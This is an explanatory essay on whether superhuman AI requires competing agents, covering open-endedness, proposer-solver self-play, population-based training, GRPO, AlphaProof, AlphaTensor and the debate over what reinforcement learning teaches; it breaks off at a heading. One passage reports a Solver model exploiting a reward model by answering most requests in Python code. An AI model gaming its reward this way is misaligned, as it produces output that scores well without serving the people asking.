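Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and possible to learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines this idea precisely. Edward Hughes also co-wrote the 2019 paper on autocurricula, so we might expect this one to argue for competition.

In the definition, an observer watches a system produce a series of "artifacts", such as aircraft designs or strategies for a game. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The size of the observer's error is ℓ(t, T), and E is the average over any randomness in the system.

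The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some later artifact T′ > T for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, something even harder to predict always lies ahead. The system is learnable if, for all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means an observer who has seen more of the series can predict the rest better. A system is open-ended for a particular observer if it meets both conditions.

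A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because the observer has nothing more to learn after learning how often each shade of grey appears. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, unrelated random pattern, the observer may be surprised each time, but the system isn't learnable because earlier patterns don't help with later ones. Novelty and learnability also depend on the observer. A mouse might find new aircraft designs novel but couldn't understand them, while a superintelligent alien might understand them easily but wouldn't find them new. An engineering student could find them both novel and learnable.

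The definition doesn't require more than one agent. It even excludes some contests, because when players keep cycling through the same strategies, their behavior stops being novel once the observer has learned the cycle.

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended because it has to outperform every human at a wide range of tasks, and people make progress by continually inventing things. They don't think that training on a fixed collection of human data will be enough. In principle, a data set could teach a model to keep making discoveries, but they consider it unlikely that anyone could efficiently assemble one in advance. They write that open-endedness is "fundamentally an experiential process".

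Their model for this process is the scientific method, in which people form a hypothesis, test it against evidence and record what they learn. This supports the experience claim, because a scientist needs a world that can show a hypothesis to be false but doesn't necessarily need a rival scientist.

The paper offers much less support for the competition claim. Hughes and colleagues describe four overlapping routes to open-ended AI (reinforcement learning, self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary algorithms) and say there are others. They give multi-agent training one paragraph, under reinforcement learning, where they write that several learners can keep changing one another's best strategy, "potentially in an open-ended manner". Their other examples include Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft without an opponent, setting its own tasks and keeping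 a library of the skills that work.

Even if the paper's whole argument is right, competition may not be necessary. Open-endedness is a property of what a system produces, and the paper doesn't show that only competition can give a system this property. Hughes and colleagues also expect open-endedness to run out in practice. AdA, an agent that trains on a huge range of generated tasks, levels off after about a month, and POET, which evolves terrains for its agents to cross, will level off once they can cross every possible terrain. The definition can't settle whether such systems can keep going without a rival, so that has to be tested by experiment.

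### Do the skills carry over?

Even in an endless contest, a learner might learn only how to win that contest. The best reason to expect broader abilities comes from human evolution. Leibo and colleagues describe a theory that human intelligence grew because people needed to manipulate others in their group to gain status. As the others became cleverer, manipulating them took more intelligence. If the theory is right, social competition produced mental abilities that people can also use to do physics.

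Other animals compete for status too. Male chimpanzees form coalitions to rise in the hierarchy, and they haven't developed science. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that autocurricula should affect other animals as much as humans, which is why they give cultural memory such a large role. Competition may have helped make humans intelligent, but it doesn't seem to have been enough.

The best-known successes of self-play in AI are in games. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo both open-ended and superhuman, but they argue that such training alone can't produce scientific or technical discoveries that draw on several fields. The rules of Go make the search for new strategies manageable, but they also limit what the search can find to ways of playing Go.

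In 2017, Sutskever expected self-play to make agents more intelligent without bound. By November 2025, he had become much more cautious. He told Patel that self-play had interested him because it offered a way to create models using computing power without data. But he called past forms of it "too narrow", and said it was useful for teaching agents negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills.

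Training without an opponent can be narrow too. In the same interview, Sutskever compared today's models to a student who spends 10,000 hours preparing for programming contests. He and Patel agreed that a student who did well after 100 hours of practice would have a better career. Models can get the first student's kind of narrow training from a large collection of programming problems, without a rival. Competition may therefore be no worse than the alternatives at teaching general skills, but the competition claim requires it to be better.

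Sutskever still thinks adversarial training has uses. He mentioned debate between models, prover-verifier training, and language models that judge another model's work with an incentive to find mistakes. In these cases, the contest serves some other task, so the skills matter even if winning the contest is unimportant in itself.

Sutskever also thinks competition could make AI systems more varied. When Patel asked why language models from different companies are so similar, he blamed pre-training on the same data. He said that if several agents work on one problem and can see what the others are trying, each has a reason to try something different. A developer could get some of this variety by giving every agent a different approach, but would first have to know which approaches were worth trying.

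## What counts as competition in training?

AI researchers use "self-play" both for a Go program that plays against a copy of itself and for a language model that writes exercises and works through them itself. Whether superhuman AI needs competing agents depends partly on whether both count as competition. Without a fixed definition, someone who believes competing agents are necessary could find a competitor in almost any successful system after the fact.

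### Three tests

Three questions help to sort the methods:

- Does another learner's behaviour change what this agent faces?
- Are the two learners' rewards opposed, so that whatever raises one lowers the other?
- Can the agent gain by making the other learner do worse?

Whether another party adapts to a learner is a separate question from whether it wants the opposite result. A tennis coach who notices a player's weak backhand and keeps hitting to it changes what the player faces, but hopes she will improve. Two archers at a tournament want opposite results, because only one can win, but neither can affect the other's shots. A chess player's opponent adapts, wants the opposite result, and benefits from the mistakes she provokes.

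Almost any change could count as a change in what an agent faces, so a useful standard has to be stricter. Leibo and colleagues define a "challenge" as a change in how well one policy does compared with others. In a two-player game, a player meets a new challenge when the opponent switches to a strategy that has a different best response. If the best response stays the same, the player has nothing new to learn from the switch.

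### Playing against a copy

AlphaGo Zero's training meets all three tests. Each side's improvements change what the other faces, the winner's +1 and the loser's −1 always sum to zero, and a player can win by setting traps as well as by building territory.

AlphaGo Zero's training counts as competitive even though the only learner is one network playing both colours. The training procedure rewards each side's moves according to that side's result, so within a game one side's win is the other's loss. A definition that ruled out shared networks would exclude the best-known example of competitive training.

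Practice against older copies of the same program is harder to classify. The first AlphaGo practised against earlier versions of itself that had stopped learning. A single fixed opponent wouldn't count as another learner, but the pool of earlier versions grew as the program improved, so its opponents kept changing in response to its learning. That seems close enough to playing against another learner.

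### Absolute Zero's puzzles

Proposer-solver training, in which one role sets tasks and another solves them, is the hardest kind to classify. A well-known example is *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which a single language model alternates between writing programming puzzles and trying to solve them. The name refers to the lack of human-written puzzles, though the model had already learned from human text and code before this training began.

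Every puzzle is based on a program, its inputs and its outputs. For example, a program might double each number in a list and add up the results, so the input 1, 2, 3 gives the output 12. The solver might have to predict the output, find an input that gives 12, or write the program after seeing some inputs and outputs.

A code executor, which is software that runs Python programs, computes the outputs from the proposer's program. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use certain risky packages, or produce different outputs on two runs.

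The executor also marks the solver's answers. If the solver has to find an input, the executor runs the program on the solver's suggestion and checks the output, so a list containing only 6 is as good an answer as 1, 2, 3. If the solver has to write the program, the executor tests it on examples the solver hasn't seen. The reward is grounded because an answer is right only if the code gives the right result.

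Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer's prompt usually contained a few earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

### What the proposer and solver earn

To decide the proposer's reward, the training procedure runs the solver on the puzzle several times and calculates the solve rate s, the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer earns

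1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

0, if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

The solver earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average reward on a puzzle is simply s.

| Solve rate | Proposer's reward | Solver's average reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As long as the solver sometimes succeeds, one role's gain is exactly the other's loss. For example, if the proposer switches from a puzzle with a solve rate of 0.75 to one with a rate of 0.25, it gains 0.5 and the solver loses 0.5.

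But neither role gets any reward from an impossible puzzle. If the proposer replaces it with one that the solver gets right a quarter of the time, both get more. No change can benefit both sides in a zero-sum game, so Absolute Zero is not zero-sum. This is only because the proposer gets nothing when the solve rate is 0. The rule that it also gets nothing when the solve rate is 1 makes no difference, since the formula 1 − solve rate already gives 0.

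Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most. Taken literally, the formula pays most for a puzzle that the solver gets right only once. In practice, chance pulls the best difficulty back towards the middle. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and has a probability p of succeeding on each. It will sometimes fail all eight attempts at a hard but solvable puzzle, and the proposer then earns nothing. The proposer's average reward is

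(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26. Above that point, the proposer does better with harder puzzles and the solver with easier ones. Below it, both do better with easier puzzles, so both benefit from avoiding very hard puzzles as well as impossible ones.

The full reward rule also penalizes the solver by 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and by 1 for a badly formatted answer. If the solver always follows the format, its average rewards at the four solve rates in the table become −0.5, −0.125, 0.625 and 1. The totals are then no longer constant, but this doesn't change the contest, because the training procedure rescales the rewards before updating the network. For each role and type of puzzle, it subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread, which cancels the effect of the 0.5 penalty.

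### Is the proposer a rival?

The proposer and solver each change the task the other faces. As the solver improves, the proposer stops getting reward for old puzzles, and its new puzzles give the solver something else to learn. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) describes the same pressure in a system that trains a proposer and a solver in alternating phases. When hard tasks become easy, the proposer has to explore further and combine more subtasks.

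In Absolute Zero, the proposer has more opportunity than the solver to gain at the other's expense. It can earn more by making the solver fail more often, up to a point. The solver would earn more from easier puzzles, but it can't directly make the proposer write them. Its reward depends on whether its answers match the executor's results, so it can treat each puzzle as an ordinary problem to solve.

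*Survive or Collapse* (2026) models a similar system and calls the proposer's objective "curriculum-shaping", which sounds like a teacher's job. But it defines that objective as making tasks as difficult as possible for the current solver, as an opponent would. Both descriptions fit Absolute Zero's proposer, which acts as an opponent when puzzles are easy and more like a teacher when they are close to impossible.

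Absolute Zero can also run without this conflict. In one variant, Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver, so the proposer got no reward when the solver failed. The overall score fell by just 1.4 points. The puzzles could still change, because training the solver also changed the proposer, which was the same network.

### The same loop with different rewards

Proposer-solver systems that look almost identical can differ in how much the roles compete. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier robot-training method that rewards the proposer when the solver fails, which puts the two in direct conflict. Without a further restriction, the proposer's safest strategy would be to set impossible tasks.

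*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a zero-sum version for language models. One model alternates between writing instructions as the Challenger and responding to them as the Solver. A reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, scores several responses to each instruction. The Challenger's reward is the negative of their average score.

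Kuba and colleagues found that the contest sometimes degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when code clearly didn't help. They therefore added a quality score of up to seven points to both players' rewards. An unmodified copy of the model awarded these points for things such as a clear instruction and a useful answer. The Challenger still gained from difficult instructions, but both players now gained from a high-quality exchange, so the game was "no longer zero-sum".

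*Search Self-play* (2025) also combines conflict with cooperation, but in separate steps. A proposed question is used only if the solver can answer it correctly with the help of retrieved documents, which shows that the answer can be found. The proposer then benefits if the solver gets the question wrong in the main attempt.

*CompassPlay* (2026) removes the direct conflict. It keeps Absolute Zero's puzzles and executor, but rewards the proposer for puzzles likely to teach the solver something useful. To estimate this, it compares the direction in which training on the new puzzle would move the solver's weights with the direction that would improve the solver's answers to 32 reference math problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between these directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

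Puzzles that the solver always or never gets right still don't earn this reward. For the rest, the reward depends on whether the puzzle would help the solver learn, so a puzzle with a solve rate of 0.25 doesn't automatically earn more than one with a solve rate of 0.75. The proposer is now more like a coach than an opponent, because it is rewarded for helping the solver learn.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) falls in between, rewarding the task designer with the difference a hint makes to the solver's score. We therefore have to look at the rewards, as well as the proposer-solver loop, to tell whether the roles compete.

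### Selection without interaction

In population-based training, copies of a model can replace one another without interacting. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* because training depends heavily on settings that developers choose, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. The best settings can also change during training.

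The method trains many copies at once, each with different settings, and repeats four steps:

1. Each copy trains for a while with its current settings.
2. The procedure measures its score on the task.
3. If the score is poor compared with the rest of the population, the procedure overwrites the copy's weights and settings with those of a better one.
4. It then changes the new settings at random, and training continues.

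Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a problem whose score is 1.2 − (x² + y²). The best possible score is 1.2, when x and y are both zero. Two copies start with both numbers at 0.9, but one copy's settings let it reduce only x, and the other's let it reduce only y. If neither changes its settings, each finishes with a score of about 0.4. A copy can get close to 1.2 without an opponent by reducing x and then switching to the other setting.

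Like the archers, the copies can't affect one another's scores, because the task and the scoring stay the same whatever the other copies do. The procedure may overwrite a weaker copy with a stronger one, so there is some conflict over which versions survive. But no copy can gain by making another perform worse, and the overwritten copy receives everything the stronger one has learned.

Jaderberg and colleagues used population-based training on machine translation as well as on video games. A translation model has no opponent, so the method doesn't depend on one. Developers can also train a population of agents that play against one another, as DeepMind did with the league that trained AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II, and the matches make that training competitive.

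### Scoring answers against one another

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, looks like a contest because it scores each answer relative to others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The training procedure then calculates the answer's "advantage":

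Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and earns a reward of 1 for each correct one. If two are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and each wrong answer has about −0.58. A correct answer counts for more when more of the others are wrong, and the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

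The answers in a GRPO group are not rivals, even though their scores relative to the group average add up to zero. They all come from the same network with the same weights, and none of them can change the question or the reward that another answer receives. The group average is only a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does on that question. PPO, an older method, typically trained a second network of similar size to estimate this baseline. GRPO doesn't need that network, which saves memory and computing power.

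*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human ratings, explains that the advantage GRPO assigns to an answer depends entirely on how the answer compares with its "peers" for the same prompt. These peers are other attempts by the same model, a bit like a student's earlier attempts at an essay. The student can compare one attempt with the others but gains nothing by making the others worse.

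Developers can combine GRPO with almost any source of tasks. Kuba and colleagues use group scoring in a contest between a Challenger and a Solver, while Liu and colleagues use GRPO to train models on fixed sets of tasks. So we can't tell from the use of GRPO whether a system has a rival.

### If an opponent is part of the environment

One could object that none of these distinctions matters, because an opponent is part of the environment. David Silver and Richard Sutton made this argument with two co-authors in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), four years before their essay on experience. The paper defines the environment as everything outside the agent's decision-making, including the agent's own body and any other agents. It compares an adaptive opponent to a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt. In both cases, what happens next depends on what the agent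 has already done.

They argue that an agent in such an environment can learn social skills just by maximising its reward. If bluffing, hiding information or varying its moves at random would earn more, a good enough agent will learn to do so. It might even do better than an agent that plays a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against the best possible opponent, but an agent that maximises reward can also exploit a weaker opponent's mistakes.

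The definition in *Reward is enough* covers opponents that learn, because it lets the environment's response depend on the agent's whole history. Many reinforcement learning methods make the stronger assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). A learning opponent violates this assumption if the state the agent sees is only the board, because the opponent may respond differently to the same position after another week of training.

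When opponents are still learning, an agent's results can get worse even if the agent and the rules stay the same, because the opponents have improved. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this instability the fundamental difference between multi-agent and single-agent learning. Once the opponents stop learning, the instability disappears, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that single-agent algorithms are then sufficient. Researchers sometimes use the same algorithms with opponents that are still learning, but *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this violates the algorithms' assumptions.

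The objection does show that people who believe superhuman AI needs experience can accept everything self-play has achieved without a separate theory of how agents learn from opponents.

*Reward is enough* argues that agents will develop the abilities that a rich environment requires. This doesn't settle whether an environment without opponents would be enough. The lone Go player had plenty of experience and still ran out of things to learn. Supporters of the competition claim can accept the paper's argument and still hold that only an environment with rivals requires enough of an agent.

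### Separating rivals from grounded rewards

A useful definition of a rival is another learner that adapts to the agent and, at least some of the time, gains by making the agent do worse. This includes the opponent in Go and Absolute Zero's proposer, although the proposer's rivalry is one-sided and stops at very hard puzzles. It leaves out CompassPlay's proposer, which adapts to the solver but gains by helping it learn. Someone who thinks superhuman AI needs a partner like that is claiming that it needs a teacher that also learns, rather than a rival.

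This definition doesn't depend on whether the reward is grounded. Kuba and colleagues' Challenger is a rival, but a reward model that predicts human preferences scores the Solver. For comparison, they used the same reward model to train another model with GRPO on an existing set of instructions. That model had neither a rival nor a grounded reward. One of Liu and colleagues' comparison models had a grounded reward but no rival. It practised on a set of games that a language model had written in advance as programs, and those programs scored its play.

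A comparison can isolate the effect of a rival only if both systems come from the same row of this table:

| | Rival learner | No rival learner |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded reward | AlphaGo Zero, where the rules of Go determine the winner | Liu and colleagues' comparison model, trained on a fixed set of programmed games |
| Ungrounded reward | Kuba and colleagues' zero-sum contest between Challenger and Solver | Kuba and colleagues' comparison model, trained with GRPO on ready-made instructions |

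## Has AI passed human experts without an opponent?

If even one AI surpassed human experts without a rival in its training, superhuman AI doesn't always need a rival. The best-known candidate, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, had no rival, but its most famous result is a silver medal, so it hadn't clearly surpassed the experts. AlphaTensor, a narrower DeepMind program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, is a better example.

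### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof's environment is Lean, a proof assistant in which people write mathematics as code and a small trusted program checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two interact. AlphaProof receives the current assumptions and the goals it still has to prove. It responds with a "tactic", a short command that, for example, simplifies an equation or splits a goal into cases. Lean either rejects the tactic or carries it out and returns the remaining goals. The attempt ends when no goals are left or the computing budget runs out.

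Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest part counts after the split. For example, if one part takes three more tactics and the other takes seven, the score from that point is −7, not −10. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

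AlphaProof uses a neural network with 3 billion weights to suggest tactics and estimate how many steps remain. A lookahead search, adapted from the one DeepMind used for board games, tries out the suggestions in Lean. A Go player eventually has to commit to a move and see how the opponent replies, but AlphaProof never has to commit to a step, so it can keep expanding the same search until it finds a proof. Hubert and colleagues compare this to a single-player game.

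The network first learned from human data. It trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. People had written far too few Lean problems for it to practise on next, so DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language. It translated each problem in several ways, producing around 80 million Lean problems.

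Many translations were wrong. On 50 test problems of Olympiad standard, the translator's first attempt was right 60 per cent of the time. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The training system chose at random which to attempt. Lean checked the results, and the network learned from the successful proofs and disproofs. This stage used the equivalent of 4,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, running for 20 days.

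### Training on one hard problem

If AlphaProof can't solve a problem by searching, it can keep learning by practising on variants of that problem. Gemini writes these variants, which include simpler cases, generalisations and intermediate results that might help, by following 791 examples of problems paired with variants. It then builds on the most promising ones for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these and the original problem, using the same trial-and-error method as before, until it solves the original or uses up its budget.

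Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

| Average computing time per problem, on one TPU | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
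| 50 days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The runs with variants used at least 100 times as much computing time as the longest search, so the variants may not explain the whole gain.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's proofs took two to three days, far longer than the contestants had.

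AlphaProof's result was remarkable, but some teenage contestants scored higher. The result shows that a program can make a lot of progress in a difficult subject without an opponent, but not that it can surpass the experts.

### Are the variants a kind of opponent?

Gemini sets problems for AlphaProof but doesn't act as its rival, because DeepMind doesn't train Gemini to adapt to AlphaProof during this process or reward it for stumping AlphaProof. One sign that a variant is promising is that its text closely resembles the original problem, regardless of whether AlphaProof fails at it.

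The part of the system that chooses what AlphaProof practises next does adapt. It prioritises new problems and those AlphaProof solves only some of the time over those AlphaProof always or never solves. But it follows a fixed rule and has nothing to gain, so it is more a scheduler than an opponent.

Trying to prove a statement can't make it harder to disprove, so the choice between proving and disproving isn't a contest between two sides, though it may also look like one. AlphaProof's training is therefore single-agent reinforcement learning with a grounded reward.

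### Programs that beat the human result

Atari video games are simpler cases. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used collection. It got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helped in games where points are rare. MuZero, also from DeepMind, learned to predict what would matter in a game and used those predictions to plan ahead. Its median score was about 20 times the human benchmark, although it scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

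Some Atari games have opponents, but these are fixed parts of the game and don't learn. (MuZero also learned Go, chess and shogi, but by self-play.) The weakness of the Atari results is that the benchmark is a professional games tester's scores, which are well below the record in many games. A program that beats them plays better than a skilled person, but not necessarily better than the best players.

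The standard for AlphaTensor is higher, because mathematicians had worked on its problem for decades. Multiplying two 2×2 grids of numbers in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to use seven, and applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 grids with 49. In 2022, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 grids with 47, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, it reduced the count for multiplying a 4×5 grid by a 5×5 grid from 80 to 76.

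DeepMind turned the search into a one-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the whole calculation. Each move subtracts a simpler block, which stands for one multiplication, and takes one point off the score. The player wins by reducing every number to zero, and the list of moves is then a correct method. AlphaTensor learned from its own games and from artificial examples made by adding random simple blocks together, not from methods that people had invented.

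AlphaTensor had no opponent and no human examples, and it improved on the best result that people had found. This refutes the general claim that going beyond human data requires competing agents. AlphaTensor can do only one thing, but the same is true of AlphaGo Zero, which people often cite as evidence for competition. Someone could still argue that *general* superhuman AI needs competing agents, and AlphaTensor's result doesn't rule that out.

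AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind presented in 2025, is more general. A language model suggests changes to a computer program, and another program runs and scores each new version. The best versions go into the model's next prompt. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth.

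AlphaEvolve's candidate programs compete for places in the prompt, but like the copies in population-based training, they aren't rivals. AlphaEvolve is still a less clear case than AlphaTensor because its language model had already learned from people, and DeepMind's account of the search doesn't show which kinds of training made the model good at suggesting changes.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also from 2025, is the best-known language model trained in this way without a rival. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had learned to predict text, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The model earned reward for correct answers and for following a set format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school contest,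 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. That is well above the typical entrant's score, but it doesn't show that the model surpassed mathematicians.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Language models have since gone much further. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which n variables must be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, even the best method needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some c greater than 1.

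Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that is eventually faster than any cⁿ algorithm with c > 1, because its exponent grows more slowly than n. The method can also count the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and Lean has checked the result. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October and published both a manuscript and a Lean version.

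In six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any space with the same basic shape as a four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly, without creases or corners. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI also says in the papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

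OpenAI gave two proofs, and Lean has checked the one that uses mathematical objects called monopoles. The other follows a research programme that Kim Morrison helped to develop. According to *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026), it uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The model therefore used tools that mathematicians had made to go beyond what they had proved.

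These results are superhuman, since experts had tried to settle both questions and failed. They are much less useful for deciding whether AI needs rivals. Anthropic's statement about the origins of its algorithm covers how the model found it but not how the company trained the model, so "no human input" leaves open how much human data the model had learned from. OpenAI's model is internal too. Without an account of the training, we can't tell whether these models practised alone, against other learners or both.

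### Does practice teach a model anything new?

Even if a company trained its model entirely by trial and error, that training might only have brought out what the model had already learned from people. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this. They studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and compared the trained models with the "base" models they started from, giving both many attempts at each problem.

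Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of which problems it can solve at all.

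In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't practised on.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as reliable, but there were more problems it never solved. The same thing happened with other models and with programming and visual problems. One base model could solve 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, while its trained version could solve 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for nearly every problem, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain why it solved more.

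They suggest that Go is different because a Go program can start from random play. Language offers vastly more possible actions, so a model has to rely on what it learned from human text to produce anything sensible. Very unfamiliar outputs are usually nonsense and earn no reward. The early training on human text makes further learning possible but also keeps the model close to familiar solutions.

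This is a serious objection to the experience claim, but it doesn't support the competition claim. If a model could already do superhuman work before reinforcement learning, it gained that ability without a rival. The objection also doesn't apply to AlphaTensor, which had no human knowledge to refine. Yue and colleagues themselves cite Silver and Sutton and suggest that longer interaction with an environment might teach models something new.

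### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Nvidia's ProRL (2025) was an early reply. It reported that a small model, trained for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed every time.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide real progress. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around one in eight, so it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256 score, but can make its answers less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems.

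Ordinary training enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult tests. In that case, the model learned from its failures because training made its wrong answers less likely and other answers more likely.

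However, the full method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is only three more problems out of 30. It is also hard to prove that a model could not already solve a problem, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt will fail all 256 about three quarters of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a larger gain by adding a teacher. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO, the usual training method, gives all the attempts the same score, and the model learns nothing. To avoid this, they showed the model a few of the teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of its ability before each round of practice. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by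 0.5 points. But the new ideas may have come from the teacher, so this is weak evidence for learning from experience alone.

### Where the dispute stands

Several studies from the second half of 2026 support Yue and colleagues, at least for fairly small models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the ones they were trained from. The trained models improved mostly by finishing answers within the length limit and being right more often, and they rarely solved anything their predecessors couldn't. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training, but the base model could solve all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. The study also found that longer training can add modest gains in reasoning.

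Other results suggest that training does more than sharpen a base model's existing preferences. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that making the base model favour its likeliest answers more strongly did not consistently reproduce training's gain on AIME problems. Taking about 4 per cent of the tokens from the trained model, at points where the two models' first choices differed, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. This suggests that training mainly changed a few important choices. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can learn behaviour it would almost never have produced before training, if the reward is accurate and frequent enough.

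Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what practice can achieve depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, practice makes them more common. If it has all the necessary skills but rarely combines them, practice can teach it to combine them, provided it succeeds often enough to get some reward. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, small models that had mastered every separate step still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of examples of how to combine the steps was enough for them to start improving.

 

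The studies mostly used small public models, and nobody outside the companies can repeat them on the models behind the proofs of autumn 2026. The distinction between sharpening and learning also matters less the more attempts the base model would need. If a base model would need a billion attempts to find a proof and a trained one needs ten, training has made the discovery possible in practice.

AlphaProof offers some evidence of this kind. By the end of its main training, it could solve about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions couldn't solve that many even with far more search.

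### What the successes have in common

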